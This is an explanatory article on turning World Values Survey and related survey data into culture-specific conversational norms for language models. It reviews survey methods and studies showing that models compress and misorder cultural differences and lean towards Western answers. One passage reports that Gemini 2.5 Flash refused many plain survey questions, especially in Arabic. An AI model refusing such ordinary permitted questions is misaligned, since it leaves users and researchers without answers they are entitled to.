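# Using survey data such as the World Values Survey to give language models culture-specific conversational norms

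## What do values surveys measure, and what is a conversational norm?

Values surveys ask samples of a country's adults what they consider important or right in areas such as family, religion, work, obedience, and trust in strangers. The best known is the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people in many countries largely the same questions. Researchers who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, have begun to turn a country's WVS answers into short written statements, place these in a model's prompt (the text it receives before it responds), and test whether its output then fits the country better. This method uses what people say they value to infer how they expect others to speak to them.

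Suppose an employee in the Netherlands and another in Indonesia each ask a writing assistant for a message to a manager whose delivery schedule they think will fail. The assistant has to choose whether to open with the criticism or with thanks, whether to name the fault or ask a question about it, and how to address the manager. Its developer has no record of how Dutch or Indonesian employees handle such messages, only WVS data such as the share of people in each country who would welcome greater respect for authority and the share who think children should learn good manners. These figures are clearly relevant to the message, but nobody could derive an opening line from them.

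### How the World Values Survey works

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the WVS in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and it has since covered more than 120 societies. The non-governmental association that runs it has its legal seat in Stockholm, its secretariat in Vienna and its data archive in Madrid (World Values Survey, *WVS Association (WVSA)*). The association sets the questionnaire and the rules, and a national team carries out the survey in each country. The teams also have to find the money, according to a call for new investigators (World Values Survey, 2025), so a country's presence in the data depends partly on whether somebody could pay for the interviews.

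Fieldwork comes in waves that last several years. Most of the language-model studies use the seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The World Values Survey master questionnaire for that wave has blocks on social values and stereotypes, happiness, trust, economic values, corruption, migration, security, science, religion, ethics and politics, followed by questions about the respondent's circumstances, but no heading about how people talk to one another.

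Each national sample is meant to represent everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, regardless of citizenship or language. The World Values Survey method record for wave 7 sets a target for the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The target is 1,200 for countries with more than two million people, 1,000 for smaller ones and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones such as China, Brazil and the United States. With an effective sample of 1,200, the margin of error for a share near one half is roughly 2.8 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to distinguish a country where 70 per cent agree with a statement from one where 40 per cent do, but not to rank two answers chosen by 35 and 37 per cent of people.

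Most respondents answer face to face, to an interviewer with a paper form or a laptop. The interviewer must read every question exactly as printed, without explaining it, and records "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it. Some countries used other methods in wave 7. The Dutch team used a web questionnaire, and the American team used the web and the telephone. This is a problem for the developer with the two employees, because the Dutch answered alone at a screen while the Indonesians spoke to an interviewer, and survey methodologists have long found that people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Some of the difference between the two countries on a question about authority or manners could come from how the teams asked it.

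The data file records answers as numbers, and the direction of the scale varies between questions. For happiness, 1 means "very happy" and 4 means "not at all happy", but for life satisfaction, 1 is the least satisfied and 10 the most. Don't-knows and refusals have negative codes, and an analyst has to remove them before calculating anything. A script that turns answers into sentences without checking the direction of each scale will get some norms backwards.

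Raw counts also need weights. Design weights compensate for some people having a better chance of selection than others, and a team can weight further to match the known make-up of the population. For the wave now in progress, WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* page lists a sample of 2,306 respondents, of whom 1,370 are women and 928 are men, so women would account for about three-fifths of any unweighted result. A separate weight evens out the sizes of the national samples. Each of the 1,528 respondents in the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany counts as 0.654 of a person, and each of the 2,012 in the World Values Survey (2024) file for Singapore counts as 0.497, which brings both countries to 1,000. This second weight matters when an analyst pools countries, but it doesn't change the percentages within one country because it is the same for every respondent there.

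Wave 7 is, as far as public listings show, still the latest with published data. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice, the World Values Survey (WVS) closed the wave in April 2024 with a final update that added India and Uzbekistan. Combined with the European study's round, the data cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. Wave 8 began in January 2024, with Canada and Thailand first, and aims to cover more than 80 countries. The WVS scheduled it for 2024 to 2026, but Alexander (2022), in the final report on the South African survey, *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, expects it to finish only by the end of 2028. National investigators see the new data before the public does. A developer who writes norms from wave 7 at the end of 2026 is therefore mostly working with answers between four and nine years old. The data are free to download,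 but the wave 7 record rules out commercial use, so a company building a product would have to take this up with the World Values Survey Association.

### The cultural map and two other frameworks

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a two-dimensional chart, the Inglehart–Welzel map, which many studies of language models use as a yardstick. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religion matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values; the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) release describes it as a measure of how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. As Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out, the map draws on ten indicators:

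- happiness, trust in other people, national pride and respect for authority;
- the importance of God, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable;
- signing petitions, an index of post-materialism (roughly, a preference for freedom and participation over order and economic security) and an index of autonomy.

The analyst standardises each person's answers and uses principal component analysis to find the two combinations of answers that capture the most variation. The analyst then scores every respondent on both combinations, averages the scores within each country using survey weights, and plots each country's two averages as a dot on the map.

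The World Values Survey release claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. This holds up better for countries than for individuals. Countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, but Greco and colleagues report that the two dimensions account for only 39 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers to the ten indicators. In a study described on the University of the Philippines page *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures*, a second map for each country shows every respondent as a point scattered around the national mean. The map also combines values that matter separately in conversation, which is a problem for someone designing an assistant. Respect for authority and belief in the importance of God both move a country towards the traditional end, so two countries can be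 close together on the map while their people hold quite different views about bosses.

Two older frameworks appear often in the same research. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, built one from questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970. He scored each country on several dimensions, eventually six. The most relevant to the message to the manager is power distance, the degree to which people with little power in an organisation expect and accept that others have more. Another is individualism, the degree to which people look after themselves and their immediate family rather than a wider group that looks after them in return. The scores describe countries, and Hofstede warned against using them to describe individuals.

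Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli social psychologist, developed a theory of individuals' values. It holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. The ten include benevolence, power and conformity, and he counts politeness and obedience as part of conformity. He arranged the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. People's scores on questionnaires about these values can change over time. Schaller (2026), in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, examined answers from 31,981 people in the United States over more than thirteen years and found that support for four of the ten values, including conformity, rose and fell twice each year.

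### Country as a stand-in for culture

Hofstede's scores and the cultural map both assign a culture to each country, as does nearly all the work on language models that draws on survey data. This limits the whole field, because countries are used for the practical reason that comparable data exist for them, which is little evidence of where cultures begin and end. In the Indonesian sample, 54 of the 2,306 respondents are from Bali, a mostly Hindu province of a mostly Muslim country, so anything distinctive about Balinese manners will hardly affect the national figure.

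The survey's own rules also blur differences within countries. In wave 7, national teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population, so speakers of smaller languages could easily have had to answer in a second language. Some samples do capture these differences, however. Hong Kong, Puerto Rico and Northern Ireland each have their own, and because of South Africa's diversity, its wave 8 team interviewed 4,000 people, about three times the usual number, in seven languages. A larger sample lets an analyst look at groups within the country, but that detail is lost if the prompt contains only a single statement about "South Africans".

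### Values, norms and conversational norms

A value is what a person says is important or desirable in general, such as respect for authority. A norm is an expectation that members of a group share about how to behave in some kind of situation. A conversational norm is a norm about how formally or directly to speak to a certain kind of person on a certain kind of occasion. For example, employees in one office may be expected to raise a problem with their manager in private and put it as a question, while those in another office are not.

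Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think one ought to do. Plenty of people interrupt each other in meetings, for example, and many of them consider it rude. In such a case, an assistant that copied common practice would give worse advice than one that followed the shared standard. In the case of the two employees, the developer would want to know both how subordinates usually phrase criticism and how phrasing it differently affects a person's reputation.

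Most WVS questions ask for personal opinions, not what people do or ought to do. Interviewers have to tell respondents that there are no right or wrong answers and that the questions are meant to learn their own opinions. A few items come closer to norms. One asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and another, on petitions, concerns conduct. But a respondent who affirms a duty is still giving a personal view, whereas a norm depends on what people believe about each other. Such beliefs are central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and think others expect the same of them. On that account, private opinions can differ completely from norms. Everyone in an office might personally welcome blunt criticism but soften their own because they believe colleagues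 would take offence. A newcomer who relied on a survey of their opinions would criticise bluntly and break the norm.

The other difficulty is that the survey answers are general. Someone in Utrecht who thinks greater respect for authority would be a bad thing may still write very carefully to the manager who decides on next year's contract. Whoever writes the norm, whether a researcher or a language model, has to infer from a view about society at large how someone would write within one relationship where something is at stake.

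Expert-written cultural knowledge avoids that inference, because people who know a culture write or check statements of its customs directly. One example is the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work on national customs and etiquette. A developer can use such a source to tell a model how a junior employee raises a problem, but the description rests on the judgement of a few people, whereas the survey has a thousand or more interviews, none of which cover the subject. Developers want one source or the other because if a prompt only names the country, the model fills in the customs from its training data.

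## What does a model get wrong when it is told only the country?

The simplest way to adapt a model to a culture is a country prompt, which names the country but supplies no data about it. For one of the two employees, it could be "The user works in Indonesia". Survey data are worth using only if they work better than that line. Recent tests suggest there is much room for improvement, because models given only a country's name tend to portray countries as too similar and are often wrong about which ones stand out.

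### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most direct test uses ratings of behaviour instead of values. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), 25,422 people in 90 societies, nearly all of them countries, rated how appropriate everyday behaviours are in different situations, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The survey's 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, arguing, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant. These ratings are much closer to norms than most WVS answers are, because each concerns a particular act in a particular place.

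In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) gave the same scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt, they named a society and asked for the average rating that respondents there would give. They averaged five estimates for every combination of society and scenario.

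They wanted to know whether the models correctly estimated the size and pattern of the differences between societies, where the pattern means which societies find a scenario more acceptable than others do. A model can get one right and the other wrong. In an example with invented numbers, people in three countries rate how acceptable it is to laugh out loud in a restaurant, and two models estimate each country's average rating.

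| | Survey average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Country B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Country C | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.0 for the survey averages and 0.5 for each model's estimates. Both models show half the spread of the survey averages, a ratio that Eriksson and colleagues call compression. Model 1's estimates still follow the survey's pattern exactly, with a correlation of 1. Model 2 has countries A and B the wrong way round, which lowers its correlation to 0.5. Somebody who relied on Model 2 would be most careful about laughing in country B, when they should be most careful in country A.

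The real models did worse than Model 2 on the pattern and slightly worse on size. The table shows the first two measures averaged over the 150 scenarios and the third averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
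| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

Survey averages contain some sampling noise, which inflates the differences between societies and weakens the correlations. Correcting for it changes little. The models' spread across societies rises to between 0.47 and 0.54 of the survey's, and the correlations, also corrected for noise in the models' answers, rise to between .26 and .40. The researchers first found the compression in GPT-5 and registered it as a hypothesis before testing the other three models.

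As the last column shows, a country prompt can seem to work well because the models were good at telling acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones within any one society. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's average ratings than 82 per cent of that society's own respondents did, and the other three models came closer than roughly half. But much of this ability reflects norms that hold nearly everywhere, such as that people may laugh at a party but not at a funeral. The models were weak at identifying where a country's customs differ from the usual ones, which is what a developer who names a country wants to know.

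The models' errors in the pattern of differences between countries are a more serious problem than the small size of those differences, and only better information about the countries can fix them. Doubling each country's distance from the average would correct Model 1 completely, but it would move Model 2's estimate for country B from half a point too low to a full point too low. In general, if estimates correlate with the truth at .3, the squared error is smallest when they are about .3 times as spread out as the truth, because most of the apparent national differences are error. By that standard, and allowing for the roughness of averages, the four models' estimates are already too spread out for their accuracy.

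Accuracy also varied greatly between behaviours. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation with the survey of .62 for kissing on the mouth and .58 for flirting, but .16 for arguing and .07 for talking, and the other models ranked the behaviours in much the same way. The models did better on behaviour that respondents tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about vulgarity more explicitly, so training data contain more about it, though they consider this provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. The ranking is unfortunate for a writing assistant, which has to judge how people talk and argue far more often than where they may kiss. Even the talking scenarios cover only whether it is all right to talk in some place, not how to say something difficult, such as telling a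 manager that a schedule will fail.

When the researchers did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, however, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed societies.

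The study does not establish whether the models lack information about particular societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. This matters because survey data would help most with the first problem, while a better prompt would solve the second. As one test, the researchers prompted the models in the language of the survey for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations rose by only .04 to .12. With Claude Opus 4.6, the spread between societies doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 of the survey's, but the correlation rose only from .24 to .29, so the estimates were hardly better ordered. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the measured differences between them in either English or Arabic. These results don't settle the question, but they are what one would expect if the models lacked a good part of the information.

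The models also had trouble with change over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 26 of the societies and 120 of the scenarios. The researchers asked each model for present ratings and for ratings twenty years earlier, then checked whether it got the direction of change right. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than always guessing that things had become more acceptable. A developer using WVS answers that are several years old therefore can't count on the model to update them.

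The main weakness of the study is its human data. The GSEN samples do not represent national populations: on average 70 per cent of respondents were students, and the typical average comes from only 54 ratings. If the models were describing whole populations correctly, a comparison with students could make them look worse than they are. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 about university students and comparing its estimates with the students' ratings, but the average correlation rose only from .28 to .30. On three values that GSEN also measured, its national averages correlated at .73 to .85 with those from the WVS and its European counterpart. If the samples are about as good for norms, they account for a small part of the shortfall. Another limitation is that the models are from 2025 and early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. GPT-5.4 did no better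 than the older GPT-5, although the comparison isn't quite fair because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

### Predicting an answer or playing a part

Eriksson and colleagues asked for a prediction about other people. Developers often word country prompts differently, for instance by telling the model where the user lives or by asking it to play somebody from that country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the choice matters. They took 101 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS and put them to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt, Spanish in Mexico and English in Kenya. They asked each question in four ways:

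- with no mention of a country, in the language of the interview;
- after the sentence "I am from Kenya";
- after the instruction "Answer as if you are from Kenya";
- after the question "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

Their measure, directional alignment, shows whether a prompt moves the model's answer towards the answers of the people concerned:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

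Here B is the model's answer to the plain English question, R is its answer to the prompt under test, and H is the distribution of answers among WVS respondents interviewed in the same language and country. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, it is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For unordered options, it is the share of answers that would have to change. A positive result means the prompt brought the model closer to the respondents, and a negative result means it moved the model further away.

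Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's respondents choose the first of four ordered options, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third. A model that picks the third option by default is at a distance of 0.50 from them. If the country prompt makes it pick the first, the distance falls to 0.17, and directional alignment is 0.33. The distance can't fall further in this example, because a single answer can't fully match a population whose answers vary. The average directional alignment in the results was much smaller.

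| Model | No country | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, it cut the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, and beat role-play in all 13 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher but gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the questions, largely because it refused many in some languages, especially Arabic.

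Wedgwood and colleagues think the wording changes the task. A model that plays a Kenyan, or answers a user who is Kenyan, still has to answer in the first person, which mixes its own default with a guess about Kenyans. When the model is asked for a prediction, it only has to guess. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that answers also moved furthest from the default under the prediction prompt, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They also ended every prompt with the same instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view", which doesn't suit a question about somebody else's view and may have made the prediction prompt less effective.

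Claude Sonnet 4.6 departs from the pattern. Its scores were practically the same whether the prompt mentioned the user's country, asked for role-play or asked for a prediction. The wording did change its answers, which moved further from its default under role-play than when the user gave a country, and furthest under prediction. But the extra movement brought them no closer to the respondents' answers. Prediction beat role-play in 7 of the 13 combinations, about what chance would produce. A developer therefore can't assume that the best wording for one model will be the best for another.

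The gains were largest for countries that differ from the model's default in obvious ways. Jordan had the highest score for three models, and Egypt, India and China also did well, while Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained little or nothing. Religion was the easiest topic. Trust in institutions was hard. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated how far Indians' trust exceeds the world average and missed that Chinese trust is well above it. This resembles the difference between kissing and talking in the GSEN study, as the models do well on contrasts that people often write about and badly on less discussed ones. Building a model for one language did not solve the problem, since Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from Arab respondents when asked to predict their answers.

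These results also make the GSEN correlations less impressive, because Eriksson and colleagues used the wording that usually works best. When they instead asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, the correlation rose by up to .10 for three models and barely changed for the fourth.

### Prompt language and explicit cultural framing

Many developers will assume that a user who writes in Turkish gets answers suited to Turkey even when the prompt doesn't name the culture. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the effect of the prompt's language with that of naming the culture. They tested 10 models with 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey in 11 languages, each standing for one country. In the prompts that named a culture, they asked the model to reply from the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person. They repeated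 every prompt 12 times.

Naming the culture helped more than changing the language. The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports that, on 23 WVS questions, the average correlation between models and people across the 11 countries was .23 when only the language varied, .44 when the prompt named the culture in English, and .38 when it named the culture in the local language. On Hofstede's power distance, the dimension closest to the message to the manager, the correlation was about zero with language alone and .62 with an English prompt that named the culture. The two kinds of cultural prompt were almost equal, at .55 in English and .57 in the local language, when a model's whole set of answers was compared with those of the country it was supposed to represent.

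The WVS correlations are higher than those for everyday norms, although the comparison is loose. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté dropped questions on which countries hardly differ, and the models did best on the importance of religion and on whether casual sex and sex before marriage are justifiable. On average, the models' answers also varied between countries nearly as much as people's did, so country prompts do not always compress differences between countries. Compression did appear on some disputed moral questions. Countries differ widely on whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, but the models' answers were much more uniform. For developers, this suggests that WVS data on religion may add little to what a model can already predict, and that data on less discussed subjects would add more.

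More troublingly, the models' answers as a whole tended to resemble those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever country the prompt named. Japanese respondents answered these questions much as the other three populations did, which makes Japan's place in this group less surprising. When an English prompt asked for an Indian perspective, for example, the models' answers correlated at .20 with those of Indian respondents and .72 with those of Americans. All ten models showed this tendency, including the Chinese ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

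Naming the culture can also make a model write in stereotypes. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro mentioned leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama 3.1, asked to answer as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Such stereotypes wouldn't show in a survey answer on a five-point scale, but they would be the first thing a manager noticed in a message.

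### Norms that fit almost anywhere

The studies described so far had models choose an option or estimate a number. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write norms in words. They took 20 film plots from each of China, India, Iran and the United States and asked people from those countries to write short rules that the plots brought to mind, such as "it is immoral to carry on an affair while married". GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots, once without a stated background and once as someone with the country's cultural background. Other people from each country then rated all the rules from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how specific they were to the culture.

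The model's rules were seldom wrong. Their average accuracy was at least 3.8 in every country and was clearly lower than that of the human-written rules only in China, by 0.2 points. But raters found them less specific to the culture than the human rules, and the researchers suspect this is partly why they seemed accurate, since people nearly everywhere will agree with a rule that is general enough. The difference in specificity was modest, and the human rules were fairly general too, as no group's average specificity was above 2.8. The human writers and raters lived in English-speaking countries, which may have made the human rules more general. Stating the country made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity. This may understate the effect of naming the country in a prompt, because a plot set in Tehran, for example, already reveals the country.

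GPT-4o's errors looked less harmless when Liu and colleagues asked it to rate norms as somebody from a given country. Chinese raters agreed moderately that "it is bad to work all of the time". Answering as a Chinese person, GPT-4o mostly disagreed, which matches a stereotype about Chinese attitudes to work. Its ratings without a stated background were closest to the ones it gave as an American and furthest from the ones it gave as a Chinese person. A country prompt can therefore produce bland rules when the model writes freely and caricature when it predicts how a group would judge something. A model writing to the Indonesian manager might be generically polite or exaggeratedly deferential, and the developer could not tell in advance which.

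### How much depends on the wording of the test

Except for the human ratings of the film rules, all of this evidence comes from models' answers to fixed-scale questions, and there is good reason to distrust those answers. People's answers also depend on how a survey words its questions, but *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* argues that a model's answer should at least stay the same when a change to the question doesn't affect its meaning, because otherwise it is hard to say that the answer represents anything. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested two such changes on a set of international survey questions: reversing the order of the options, and asking for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the real differences between cultures.

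*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of the prompts and found that average answers differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tendency to favour options near the end of the list. This also happened when the prompt gave the model a persona. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen (2026) compared the cultural signal in a dozen models' answers with the noise from repeated sampling and from the framing of the question. The noise was larger than the signal in 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. A model's position near some country on the cultural map may therefore only reflect how the question was phrased.

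*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that some evaluations rely on a single answer to each question. Wedgwood and colleagues appear to have done so, as their 21,008 answers work out at exactly one for each question, model, framing and combination of language and country. An option-order effect of 0.20 is also nearly three times their best alignment score. Their main result is more reliable than these problems suggest, because each score averages over about 1,300 questions, so chance errors largely cancel. A preference for later options also affects both the baseline and the prompted answers, so part of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction had an advantage in all 13 combinations, which is hard to attribute to chance. That advantage could still partly reflect the wording of the prompts, because they tried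 only one sentence for each framing. The scores for individual countries are less reliable, and the differences of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6's country prompts are meaningless.

The GSEN results are more robust. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a number instead of offering a list of options, averaged five answers, and repeated part of the test with a direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. In every version and every model, the differences between societies were too small, and the average correlation across societies never exceeded .33. The researchers did not reverse the scale, so a bias toward one end of it remains possible, but a bias that pushed all societies' scores the same way would not change the order in which a model ranks them.

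Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's repetitions show that the models were fairly consistent when the prompt stayed the same, with 87 per cent of answers matching the most common one. They do not show how the models would respond to other wordings or a reversed scale, and the gap between .55 and .57 is too small to matter. The evidence that models lean towards a few rich countries is stronger, since the pattern appeared in ten models under three kinds of prompt, and Nguyen also found that models cluster near Western, English-speaking positions. The objection has little bearing on the finding that GPT-4o's film rules were too generic, because people judged the rules themselves. It applies more to GPT-4o's ratings in the role of a Chinese person, because the researchers sampled 30 answers per norm but used only one wording.

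A fair test of norm prompts, which add written norms to the country's name, should therefore compare them with a country-only prompt in the wording that works best for the model, repeated with the answer options in both orders. Comparing them with a prompt that names no country, or with a single role-play prompt, would make the norms look more useful than they are.

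## Which survey questions bear on formality, group harmony and respect for authority?

Written norms can improve on a well-worded country prompt only if the survey questions behind them relate to how people talk. For the message to the manager, the most relevant values are probably respect for authority, group harmony and formality. The WVS has no questions on group harmony or formality, and its question on respect for authority concerns the future of society. Other surveys have more relevant questions, but each covers fewer countries or measures something slightly different.

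The core questionnaire of the World Values Survey has many questions, but none about the way people talk to each other. *Should LLMs be WEIRD* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), which used the seventh wave to test language models, counts 45 items on social values and stereotypes, 49 on trust and membership of organisations, and 61 on politics. A few items mention talking, such as those on how often people discuss politics with friends or get news by talking with friends or colleagues.

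### Respect for authority

Question 45 in wave 7 of the World Values Survey asks about "greater respect for authority". The interviewer introduces "a list of various changes in our way of life" that might happen soon and asks whether each would be good, bad, or something the respondent doesn't mind. The other changes on the list are less importance placed on work and more emphasis on technology. IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys, lists the same introduction for wave 5. Someone who answers "good" is giving an opinion on how society should change, but they don't say who counts as an authority or what anyone should do or say to show respect.

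The word "greater" causes a further problem, because the answer depends on how much respect people think there is already. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people rate respect for authority in their countries from 0 to 10. An Australian thinks it is 4 and would like it to be 6. A Malaysian thinks it is 8 and is content. The Australian will answer "good" and the Malaysian "don't mind", although the Malaysian prefers a higher level of respect.

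Real answers fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Among people in the World Values Survey samples who gave an answer, 58 per cent in Australia said "good", compared with 53 per cent in Malaysia. Hofstede's power-distance scores, by contrast, put Malaysia at or near the top of the world and Australia far below it. The survey counts are unweighted, so a five-point gap means little, but the answers clearly don't show Malaysia to be the more deferential country. Other countries differ more, with 44 per cent saying "good" in Cyprus and 76 per cent in Egypt. "Good" was still the most common answer in all four countries, so a norm based only on the most common answer would be the same for each.

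The wording has since changed in at least one country. The Greek questionnaire for wave 8, the World Values Survey's *2024-2026 ΠΑΓΚΟΣΜΙΑ ΕΡΕΥΝΑ ΑΞΙΩΝ 8Ο ΚΥΜΑ ΒΑΣΙΚΟ ΕΡΩΤΗΜΑΤΟΛΟΓΙΟ ΕΡΕΥΝΑΣ* (2025), drops the introduction about changes in our way of life and has interviewers ask about greater respect for authority by itself. Its word for authority, *exousia*, also means political power, so a Greek respondent could easily think of the government before a manager.

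Good manners and obedience appear in a question about bringing up children. Respondents choose up to five especially important qualities from a list of eleven that children can learn at home. Because of this limit, the question measures priorities, and a parent who leaves out good manners may still care about them a great deal. According to King's College London's *Parenting priorities*, wave 6 also omitted good manners from the list, which could have raised the shares for the remaining qualities. What people want from a child at home is also weak evidence of what they expect from an adult who has to contradict a manager.

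Obedience also affects the cultural map indirectly, through the autonomy index. *Inglehart's values*, a list of questions behind the map, shows that the index rises with mentions of independence and determination and falls with mentions of obedience and religious faith. A country can therefore score low on autonomy largely because its people want children to be religious.

In another WVS question, respondents rate from 1 to 10 how essential it is to democracy that "people obey their rulers". The question is about what democracy means, so someone who firmly believes in obedience could still rate it as inessential to democracy.

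### Group harmony

The questions closest to group harmony in the wave 7 core questionnaire are about how much people trust their family, neighbours and strangers. Trust is different from harmony, since people may avoid open disagreement with colleagues because they don't trust them. The World Values Survey's Greek questionnaire for wave 8 includes a statement about trying to be oneself rather than following others, but people who agree with it can still be tactful.

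Regional surveys have more relevant questions. The Asian Barometer, which studies political attitudes in East and Southeast Asia, has included a set of statements about traditional values, with four answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Three of the statements are that members of a group should avoid open quarrels to preserve its harmony, that people should not insist on an opinion when their co-workers disagree, and that people should not question a teacher's authority. Because these statements are worded as rules of conduct, they are much closer to injunctive norms than the WVS questions are. However, the developer would still not learn from them how an Indonesian employee raises a problem that somebody has to raise, and would have no Dutch answers to compare with the Indonesian ones.

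Adding regional surveys would not easily solve this. Zhou and colleagues considered the Asian, Arab and African barometers but rejected them because differences in questions, sampling and timing make their results hard to compare.

The most direct question comes from Pew Research Center's *Survey of Religion and Social Life* (2023), conducted in South and Southeast Asia in 2022. Respondents chose between the statement that people should be allowed to voice opinions publicly even if this upsets others and the statement that "harmony with others is more important than the right to speak one's opinion". Interviewers could record that a respondent said it depended on the situation, but they could not offer that as an answer. This makes the question less useful for writing conversational norms, which depend heavily on the situation.

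Pew Research Center (2024) published answers to the same choice from five Asian publics, and the societies were split. A blanket norm that Asians put harmony first would therefore be a poor one, even in the region where people most often expect it to hold. The question also concerns a right to speak in public, which someone could firmly defend without ever thinking of speaking up to a manager.

The *PALS Master Questionnaire*, from SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group that studies attitudes to liberal ideas, includes a six-point scale that runs from everyone being free to live as they want to everyone living by society's values for the sake of social cohesion. The scale measures general support for conformity but not how conformists talk to each other.

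Besides his ten values for individuals, Schwartz described seven orientations that distinguish whole societies. One of these is "harmony", by which he means fitting in with the world and nature as they are instead of trying to master and change them. In his data, Western European countries tend to score high on harmony and Confucian East Asian countries low, so a developer who mistook it for group harmony would tell a model that Italians avoid open disagreement more than Koreans do. Another orientation, "embeddedness", is closer to group harmony. In societies that score high on it, people find meaning through their group and avoid acts that might disturb its solidarity or the traditional order. But embeddedness is still a broad measure, because it also covers tradition, security and obedience.

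### Formality

The WVS has no questions about the small choices that make speech formal or informal, such as whether a Dutch employee calls the manager *u* or *je*, or whether an Indonesian employee puts *Bapak* or *Ibu* before the manager's name. It does record which language people normally speak at home.

Power distance is the usual proxy. In the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, researchers calculate it from four questions:

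power distance = 35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Each m is a country's average answer to the question with that number, on a scale from 1 to 5, and C is a constant that brings the scores into a convenient range.

- m7 is about how important it is to have a boss who consults you on decisions about your work. Higher numbers mean less important.
- m2 is about how important it is to have a boss you can respect, on the same scale.
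- m20 is about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from never to always.
- m23 is about whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

Only m20, which measures fear of contradicting the boss, has to do with speech, and it is probably more useful for the message to the manager than the whole index. Respondents report what they have seen other people do, so their answers come close to a descriptive norm. In the index, a one-point rise in this fear counts as much as a one-point rise in agreement that nobody should have two bosses, so two countries can have the same score even though employees in one are much more afraid to speak up.

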